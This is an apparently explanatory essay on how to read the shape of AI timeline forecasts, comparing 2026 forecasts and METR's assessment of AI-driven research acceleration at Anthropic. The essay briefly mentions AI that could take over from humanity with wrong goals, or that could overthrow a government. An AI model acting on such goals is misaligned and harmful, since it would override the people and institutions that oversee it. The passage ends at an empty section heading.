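# The shape of AI timeline distributions and what it implies for strategy

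## What does the shape of a timeline forecast tell you that a single year does not?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as writing software without human help or outperforming people at most jobs. Company heads, academics and specialist forecasting groups publish such forecasts, and the press usually reports them as a single year. A timeline distribution gives a probability for each possible arrival date and for the milestone never arriving. Two people can both answer "about five years" and still disagree about whether the milestone could plausibly arrive next year and whether a decade-long project is worth starting, which are the things a planner most needs to know.

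### Reading a distribution

The easiest place to start is cumulative probability, the chance that the milestone has arrived by a given date. It can only rise as the date moves later. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published forecasts for the full automation of coding at AI companies. One of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, gave 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. That puts 20% on the five years in between and 20% on everything afterwards, "never" included. (Halstead's model had come out at 70% and nearly 90%. He thought that too confident and lowered both figures by hand.)

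The mode is the most likely single year, the peak of the curve. The median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. They differ when a forecast is skewed, as nearly all AI forecasts are, because the milestone can't arrive earlier than today but can arrive very late. *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives an example. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a forecast for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028, but it gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and its median was 2030.

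The 80% interval runs from the date with a 10% chance of arrival by then to the date with a 90% chance. Kokotajlo's ran from 2027 to somewhere past 2050, and one chance in five lay outside even that span. The probability on dates long after the median is the right tail. Ord points out that nearly everyone who heard this forecast as "four years" would take it to mean between three and five. A policymaker who had seen the whole curve would more likely conclude that the thing could happen next year or six presidential terms from now. (Kokotajlo has since moved to much earlier dates.)

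Confusing the mode with the median has already led to misleading news reports. In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo's group had pushed back its predictions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that the articles had compared an old modal year with the output of a new model run that used median settings. The mode of a forecast with a long right tail is earlier than its median, so the comparison exaggerated the delay. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

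As years pass without the milestone, the number to watch is the hazard rate, which is the chance that the milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. Suppose a forecast puts 50% on the years before 2032 and 10% on 2032 itself. If the milestone has not arrived by the start of 2032, only half of the original probability remains, so the hazard rate for 2032 is 10% divided by 50%, or 20%.

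Forecasters seldom quote the mean date, with good reason. Calculating it requires multiplying each date by its probability and adding up the results, but "never" has no date. Treating "never" as infinitely far away makes the mean infinite, even if its probability is only 1%. Leaving it out gives the average only for those futures in which the milestone arrives. The median exists as long as the probability of "never" is below 50%, but the upper end of the 80% interval exists only if that probability is below 10%.

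Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked separately whether a milestone would occur and, if so, when. The milestone was AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) gave it an 80% chance of occurring, with a median arrival year of 2047 if it does. The chance of arrival by 2047 is therefore only about 40% (half of 80%), so the overall median is later than 2047.

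### Which milestone, and how well defined

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation. Ord's examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, or that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra used an older definition that required an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

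The AI Futures Project forecasts narrower milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines Automated Coder (AC) as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) covers research as a whole, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts at almost every kind of mental work. Under the test in *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), such a system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

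SAR probably comes before TED-AI. Ryan Greenblatt argues in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* that a TED-AI, being better than top experts at everything, could also automate AI research, setting cost aside. An AI that can automate AI research might not be a TED-AI, because it could still be weaker than people in other areas, such as vision.

Vague milestones widen a forecast. Ord compares artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can do almost everything, to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers at the bottom can sensibly plan to climb into it, but as the haze thickens they can't agree on when they entered. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how AI would progress would have to spread some probability over the years in which people would argue about whether AGI had arrived.

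The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. A 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans in every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations, though the two sound nearly alike. Anyone who hears only "AGI", without knowing which one the speaker means, needs a forecast that covers both.

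Forecasting models have the same problem. The original AI Futures Model relied on "time horizon", the length of coding task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to AC. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. If horizons double every four months, as he estimated the following April, those thresholds are about ten doublings apart, or nearly three and a half years. The uncertain setting for whether the trend speeds up has an even larger effect. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that this setting alone could move AC from 2028 to 2049.

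METR's note suggested that more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up the work, could give much tighter intervals. The AI Futures Project adopted coding speed-up as its favoured measure in August 2026. Kokotajlo guessed that AC corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, while the full model implied 32-fold. He expected the gain (the speed-up minus one) to double every five months, and at that pace the two thresholds are less than four months apart. This supports METR's suggestion as far as the threshold is concerned, but the size of today's speed-up is still disputed.

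Demanding milestones also widen a forecast, even when they are clearly defined. The date of top-expert-dominating AI is the date of the automated coder (AC) plus the time between the two, and both parts are uncertain. In the AI Futures Model of December 2025, going from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence took only months in some simulations, while in others progress stalled until more computing power became available. The model also links an early AC to faster progress afterwards, so the two uncertainties tend to add up rather than cancel out.

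Slowing growth also lengthens the right tail. Effective compute is the computing power used in AI development, adjusted upward for better algorithms. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of how much effective compute a milestone requires spans a factor of 1,000. That range covers three years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, but nine if it grows tenfold every three years. The AI Futures Project expects growth in both compute and human labour to slow further out, which spreads the same uncertainty over more years in the right tail.

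Since August 2026, the group has also assumed in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which shrinks this tail. Someone who wants to predict the actual date has to account for the chance that governments or companies slow development.

### Two forecasts with the same median

A lognormal distribution is a convenient shape for waiting times. It is a bell curve on a scale of multiples, so half the median wait and twice the median wait are equally far from the middle. It has two parameters, the median and the spread, usually written σ. The 80% interval runs from the median divided by e^(1.28σ) to the median multiplied by e^(1.28σ).

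Two forecasters might both give a median of five years, one with a spread of 0.4 and the other with a spread of 1.4. For the first, the multiplier is e^(1.28 × 0.4), or about 1.67, and dividing and multiplying the median by it gives an 80% interval of roughly three to eight years. For the second, the multiplier is about 6, and the interval runs from ten months to thirty years. Both curves assume that the milestone eventually arrives, so both have a mean.

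| | Concentrated (σ = 0.4) | Broad (σ = 1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 years | 5 years |
| 80% interval | 3 to 8 years | 0.8 to 30 years |
| Chance of arrival within 2 years | 1% | 26% |
| Chance of arrival after 15 years | 0.3% | 22% |
| Mode | 4.3 years | 0.7 years |
| Mean | 5.4 years | 13.3 years |
| Hazard rate in the sixth year | 35% | 10% |

Widening a forecast around a fixed median makes both very early and very late arrival more likely. A very uncertain forecaster therefore has more reason to worry about the next two years, and to allow for a wait of decades, than a confident one with the same median, though people often hear "I'm very uncertain" as a reason for calm. In December 2025, Kokotajlo kept his median where it was and increased the uncertainty in both directions, with about a 9% chance of upheaval by the end of 2026 and a somewhat greater chance that AGI would take decades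 longer.

Two statements drawn from the same broad forecast can also sound like rival opinions. Someone can truthfully say that there is a one in four chance of arrival within two years, and also that the wait is more likely to be over five years than under two. Ord suspects that a substantial amount of public disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same curve.

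The two forecasts also imply different remaining waits if five years pass without the AI arriving. The concentrated forecast then gives even odds of arrival within another year and a half, and the broad one gives even odds within almost eight more years.

### Early is not the same as narrow

The median measures how early a forecast is, and the interval measures how wide it is. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast had an early median and a wide interval. A lognormal with a median of 30 years and a spread of 0.05 would be late and concentrated, with an 80% interval of 28 to 32 years. Few people have grounds for such precision about the distant future. A spread of 0.4 gives an 80% interval of three to eight years around a five-year median, but 18 to 50 years around a 30-year median. Late forecasts therefore tend to span more years than early ones, even when their proportional uncertainty is no greater.

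A forecast can be early without being narrow, but the two are easy to confuse when forecasts move quickly. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. That is early, but it leaves another 35–65% for later dates, and those figures alone don't show whether that probability falls mostly in 2028 and 2029 or is spread over decades.

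A five-year median isn't enough to choose between a two-year project and a ten-year project if each is useful only when finished before the milestone. Each project's chance of finishing in time also depends on how spread out the forecast is. Under the concentrated forecast, the short project has a 99% chance and the long one about 4%, so the long one would have to do about 24 times as much good to be worth choosing. Under the broad forecast, the chances are 74% and 31%, and two and a half times as much good is enough. Ord made a similar calculation for writing a book, which he estimates takes about five years to have a real effect. He saw a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book kept 80% of the value he would otherwise have expected from it.

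## How wide are the forecasts that people hold now?

The best-known forecasts moved a long way during 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had brought his median for the automated coder (AC) forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes in August. At that point Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029. METR then estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up far more than the group's model had predicted. After that, in the 10 November update, every contributor said that SAR would probably arrive during 2027. That is earlier than the date Kokotajlo had given in April for AC, an easier milestone.

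In November, Lifland and colleagues made forecasts using several methods, with central estimates ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. This sixteen-month range is not an 80% interval, because each estimate has its own uncertainty. Several of the estimates also use data from Anthropic, so they could all be wrong in the same direction.

Later remarks show the width better. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo called full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027, and otherwise "maybe 2028, maybe 2029". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought SAR in 2027 somewhat less likely than not. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that if nobody slowed development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. If he gives that outcome a 10–25% chance, at least three-quarters of his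 probability falls within about two years, so his forecast is concentrated.

For top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), the group's November figure was 35–65% before 2028. In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

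Leaders at Google DeepMind also expect AGI soon. The company described it as close when it launched an institute in September to study what comes next, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. In October, the press reported that its chief founder, Demis Hassabis, expected AGI within two to three years, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. On 25 November, co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, his term for AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. This is a much lower bar than TED-AI, which must beat top experts at nearly everything, so Legg's 65% is compatible with a figure of 35–65% for TED-AI.

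### The forecasts side by side

The table is ordered roughly from earliest to latest median. Few forecasters publish a full 80% interval, so the last column gives whatever else they have said about their distribution.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Median | Other points on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, Nov 2026 | SAR, if no deliberate slowdown | 2027 | Central estimates by method: Feb 2027 to mid-2028 |
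| Lifland and colleagues, Nov 2026 | TED-AI, if no deliberate slowdown | Around 2028 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg, Nov 2026 | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval: 2027 to after 2050 |
| Metaculus forecasters, Dec 2024 | AGI, including general robotics | 2031 | 25% by 2027 |
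| 59 AI safety leaders, Feb 2026 | AI able to automate over 90% of the job roles of 2025 | 2033 | 25% by 2030 |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 80% interval: 3 to 100 years away |
| Erdil, Nov 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | About 20% before 2029 for AI beyond any human expert |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, Apr–May 2026 | AGI that most of the panel accepts as AGI | 2050, if before 2100 | Middle half: 2039 to 2065; 20% chance of not arriving before 2100 |

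The narrowest forecast from a prominent figure, which is older than most of these, came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2025, he expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly no later than 2030, so his forecast has almost no right tail.

Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 was much broader, despite its early median. Ord's Forethought essay divides it by US presidential term, with a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and the remaining 24% spread over later terms.

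Ord's median is eight years later than Kokotajlo's was, but the two curves are proportionally about as wide as each other. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival within about one year and a 10% chance of a wait of more than 25 years, so the long wait was at least 25 times the short one. Ord's interval runs from 3 to 100 years, a factor of 33. Both curves also stretch further to the right than the lognormal would. Ord's median wait of 12 years is four times the short end of his interval, but the long end is more than eight times the median.

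The Metaculus figures come from a public forecasting site where more than a thousand people had answered the question by December 2024. Ord described the site's curve in early 2026 as very broad, with the same early peak and long right tail. The question's definition of AGI includes robotics, which makes it a poor match for forecasts about office work or research.

### One person's doubt and a group's disagreement

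A survey can produce a narrow range of answers even when every respondent is very unsure. The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders asked its 59 respondents for the year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of having been developed. The middle half of their answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and all fell between 2027 and 2045. The spread of these answers shows how much the respondents disagreed about the median, but not how wide each person's own forecast was.

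The 48 people who answered a second, optional question typically gave 2030 as the date for a 25% chance of AGI, which allows a rough estimate. A typical respondent therefore expected a 25% chance within about four years and a 50% chance within about seven. A lognormal through those two points has a spread of about 0.8 and an 80% interval from mid-2028 to around 2046. Its middle half covers about eight years, from 2030 to 2038. The middle half of the respondents' medians covers only five years, so treating that range as the community's uncertainty would be overconfident.

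Averaging everyone's curves with equal weight gives a forecast that includes both each person's uncertainty and the disagreement between people. Its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their means. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each made up about half of the total variation in the first waves of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. With an even split, the combined forecast has twice the variance of a typical expert's forecast, and so about 1.4 times the standard deviation. The finding covers all the panel's questions about AI, so the split for AGI dates alone could differ.

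A combined curve can be broad because each forecaster is unsure or because confident forecasters disagree. In forecasts from 2023, the breadth comes mostly from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, each drew a curve for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Ord notes that their medians were far apart but their curves overlapped a great deal, and suggests that it would be reasonable to adopt a mixture of all three. Ord also cites Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading forecasts of transformative AI, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

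### What the question asks, and who answers it

The latest median in the table, 2050, comes from a question with several requirements beyond ability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel's members would agree that AGI exists. Besides beating 90th-percentile professionals at 90% or more of their useful non-physical tasks, the system has to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. A system that a laboratory kept for its own research would not count, however capable. The date also includes the time the panel takes to agree. However, a 90th-percentile professional is easier to beat than the world's best expert. The survey doesn't show how much each requirement affected the answers.

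The 2050 median is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the typical expert thought 80% likely. Adjusting for this gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though these figures are approximate because they combine medians from two different questions. The overall median then falls in the late 2050s, and the 80% interval extends past the end of the century. The panel answered in April and May, so its forecasts do not reflect the news that changed other forecasts in November.

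Apart from the possibility of no AGI this century, the expert panel's distribution is only slightly wider, proportionally, than the safety leaders'. The panel gave a 25% chance of AGI within 13 years and a 50% chance within 24, a ratio of 1.85. For the safety leaders, the equivalent waits were four and seven years, a ratio of 1.75. The two groups disagree much more about how far away AGI is than about how precisely anyone can predict its arrival.

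In an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines could do all tasks better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but the median for all occupations was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, and the 69-year gap can't reflect a coherent view of the technology. Perhaps people who are asked about a whole occupation think of awkward parts of the job that they forget when asked about separate tasks.

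Those medians are a useful warning about wording but a poor guide to what researchers think now. In a similar survey in December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI announced an AI solution to one such problem in September 2026, and that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

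The safety leaders estimated when machines could do more than 90% of roles better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2023 question about occupations was similar but covered all of them. The middle half of the safety leaders' medians spanned five years, while the middle half of the researchers' medians for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The lower threshold probably accounts for some of the difference, because the last few occupations may be the hardest to automate. More than two years of rapid progress also separated the surveys.

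The safety leaders were also a selected group. They were attending a meeting on existential risk, and someone who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to make a career of preparing for it. The survey's narrow range is therefore weak evidence that AI experts in general agree. The question's wording also affected at least one respondent, who would have given dates one to three years earlier if it had covered only jobs done on a computer, because robots seemed likely to be the last obstacle.

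### Disagreement about the same milestone

Comparing Kokotajlo with Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, is the best way to test whether forecasters who seem to disagree still do when they answer the same question. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, so they seem to be more than a decade apart. But full automation may also require robots and the replacement of a great deal of physical work. Patel asked both about an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo thought this more than 50% likely, and Erdil about 20%.

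Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagree, but by less than one would think from their medians. By Patel's account, they agreed that the difference in probability was not huge and that a serious plan is needed under either figure. Most of the gap comes from their disagreement about whether AI can keep improving itself through many rounds of research without more computing power. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance of happening over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

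Kokotajlo's own forecast has changed by nearly as much. In early 2026, he gave a 28% chance of AI at the level of top experts before the current presidential term ends in January 2029. Erdil's 20% in November was closer to that 28% than to Kokotajlo's new figure. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

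Comparing forecasts for the same milestone can also reveal disagreement between people who give the same date. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) accepts much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but does not expect TED-AI in 2027. He argues that the evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait usually doubt the step from SAR to TED-AI, because AI may need data from other fields that better research alone can't supply. Someone with that view can have a narrow forecast for SAR and a wide one for TED-AI.

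Mowshowitz distinguishes several other events that people mean by "timelines", including the first large effects on the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A planner needs the date of whichever event would make the plan useless. A plan to improve security at AI companies could become useless at SAR, while a plan to retrain workers could stay useful until widespread automation, which might come years later.

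## What evidence could justify a concentrated forecast?

To put most of the probability within two or three years, a forecaster needs to know roughly how far AI is from the milestone and how fast it is progressing. The faster the progress, the less the distance affects the arrival date. Evidence that progress is fast can therefore narrow a forecast even when nobody has learned anything new about the milestone. This happened in November 2026 after one set of measurements from one company.

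### Distance divided by speed

Forecasting models often represent a milestone as a threshold of effective compute. Nobody knows where the threshold is, so forecasters give it a range, usually in factors of ten. A simple division turns that range into years:

years of uncertainty = factors of ten in the range ÷ factors of ten gained per year

Doubling every year is a gain of about 0.3 factors of ten per year. AI that speeds up AI research brings the dates even closer together, because each factor of ten takes less time than the one before. The table shows the time between reaching the lowest plausible threshold and the highest.

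| Growth in effective compute | Range of three factors of ten | Range of six factors of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 factors of ten a year | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1 a year | 3 years | 6 years |
| 1 a year at first, 20% faster after each factor of ten | 2.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 1 a year at first, twice as fast after each factor of ten | 1.3 years | 1.4 years |

In the last row, increasing a forecaster's possible error about the threshold from a factor of a thousand to a factor of a million would widen the range of dates by only two months.

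All of this assumes that the forecaster knows the growth rate. Someone who knew that the threshold was three factors of ten away, but thought growth could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1 factors of ten a year, would still have to allow for a wait of three to ten years. A narrow forecast therefore depends mainly on evidence about the rate, which is sometimes better than the evidence about levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the length of coding task that AI models can complete, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. One plausible systematic error moved the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. If task lengths double every four months, an error of that size shifts the date at which models reach a given task length by only about five months.

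### How progress could feed on itself

In the AI Futures Model, the speed of software progress depends on how much research gets done and how hard new improvements are to find:

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

Software efficiency is how much ability developers get from a given amount of computing power. Research effort is the rate at which a company runs experiments, multiplied by its "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments worth running. The exponent β represents how improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, a company whose software has become ten times as efficient needs ten times the research effort to keep growing at the same rate. Progress accelerates only if AI raises research effort more than tenfold.

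In the model, AI systems gain research taste as effective compute grows, and they replace the human researchers with the worst taste first. The company's average taste therefore rises slowly at first, then much faster once AI has better taste than nearly everyone. Coding is automated separately, when effective compute reaches the threshold for the automated coder (AC).

This structure doesn't produce a narrow forecast by itself. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published forecasts for AC that started from the same model. Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

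### When the assumption fixes the date

Critics argued that the assumptions of an older model, which the same group used for *AI 2027*, determined its answer in advance. That model extended the trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and in 40–45% of its runs each doubling took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24, and infinitely many doublings take only 40 months in total, so the trend passes any threshold, however distant, within that time.

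A critic reran the model with starting task lengths between 15 milliseconds and four hours, and found that the accelerating runs hardly changed. This is because a milestone ten doublings away arrives after 26 months in those runs, and one thirty doublings away arrives after 38. The extra twenty doublings multiply task length by about a million but add only 12 months, whereas without the acceleration they would add more than six and a half years. The accelerating runs made up nearly half of the total, so they largely determined the early half of the forecast, including the median.

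The forecasters replied that the starting point did matter, since the critic's own chart showed medians from 2027 to 2035. They also said they would have thought acceleration much less likely if AI could manage only very short tasks. But they accepted that the model behaved unreasonably with very low starting values, and that they should have given the assumption more prominence. The critic's second complaint was that the model also multiplied progress by a separate speed-up from AI research assistance, perhaps counting the same evidence twice. The forecasters considered these to be two different mechanisms.

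Some of this sensitivity remains in the coding speed-up method the group adopted in August 2026, which assumes that the gain from AI keeps doubling at a steady pace. Kokotajlo's version started from a twofold speed-up and gave May 2028 for AC. Starting from 1.04, which he considered roughly a lower bound, would delay AC by only about two years. Doubling the gain every ten months instead of every five would delay it nearly as much, so someone who doubts that the doubling will continue has little reason to accept the date.

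The older model lacked a measurement of how much AI was actually speeding up research. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced it with a model that put full coding automation three to five years later, largely because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. The November evidence is directly relevant to that estimate.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

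METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

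METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

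That interval comes from METR's main analysis. Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

A one-time jump in AI capabilities brings every later forecast date forward by the same amount without changing the spread, whereas faster growth also narrows the spread. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, with no change in the underlying pace. The scores of unreleased models rule out that explanation. But when dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart, a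 jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted well.

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but is substantially uncertain about this. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers told METR of "signs of life". Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

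Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence for some acceleration is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for its cause is much weaker, and readers have to trust METR's judgement on that.

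Anthropic's figures lend some support. In August, the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from the private version of that report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup. Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low.

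Progress has also sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as earlier kinds of model on three of its four measures, and no faster on the fourth. Companies changed how they trained and ran models in several ways at around the same time. Faster progress is therefore weak evidence that AI is improving itself unless someone can rule out such changes, and METR's reasons for ruling them out are mostly redacted.

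### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.)

AI progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. If software previously supplied half of all progress, it would now have to improve three times as fast. If it supplied two-thirds, it would have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three for this multiple.

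Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra's range therefore becomes four to nine.

The last step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier improvements, so keeping up the pace now takes even more labour. Cotra estimates a speed-up of about ten, with wide uncertainty. This is equivalent to each researcher doing ten days of work per day, rather than to having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way.

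That is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported informally. Cotra writes that if such gains keep compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same calculation can count against METR's explanation, because anyone who finds a tenfold speed-up of researchers implausible has reason to doubt that AI doubled the pace.

### From a doubled pace to 2027

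Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Roughly, a 1.9-fold pace is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of that is about 0.7. They judged this to be five months ahead of the speed-up in *AI 2027*. Earlier in the year, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%. Those percentages covered many quantitative predictions, whereas the five-month lead concerns only the boost from AI.

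The group then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive in several ways.

| Method | What it extends or assumes | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, with no further speed-up from automation | July or September 2027 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per index point | The growing boost to research from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
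| Labour speed-up | Exponential growth in staff estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | AI can keep improving itself through software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The first method best answers the older criticism. It gives 2027 even though it assumes no further acceleration, so the date doesn't come from an ever-steeper curve. The date does depend on the recent pace being real and lasting, and on how good AI's research taste already is.

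Filtering a model's simulations is a bolder use of the evidence. The AI Futures Model normally runs many simulations, each with different values for its uncertain settings. The group kept only those in which AI progress had sped up 1.7-fold by November 2026. In the median remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September, and further automation then sped up progress again. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gave later dates, because the simulations that met the November requirement had typically been accelerating faster than the two figures imply.

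Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Filtering works well if reality is one of the model's unlikely cases. But the surprise could also mean that the measurement is wrong or that the model is missing something. The surviving simulations may then be a poor guide to what comes next. The group looked for faults in its model and reached no strong conclusions.

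A rough calculation shows how much the filter depends on METR's reliability. A 4% chance is odds of 24 to 1 against. Someone who accepted those odds would reach even odds only if METR's findings were 24 times as likely with a 1.7-fold speed-up as without one. If the findings were only ten times as likely, the probability would be about 29%, whereas the filter in effect treats the 1.7-fold speed-up as certain.

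The 4% came from one model, and other evidence already pointed to something larger. Mowshowitz notes that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and thought that forecasters who changed their minds in November should have done so earlier. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If the 80% share still held, METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers would give an AI speed-up of about 1.3, which is within Greenblatt's range and so not very surprising. Whether November's evidence should change a forecast greatly or only slightly therefore depends largely on whether one uses 1.9 or 1.4. Mowshowitz warns that small differences in acceleration can produce dramatic differences in forecast dates.

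### Is AI causing the speed-up?

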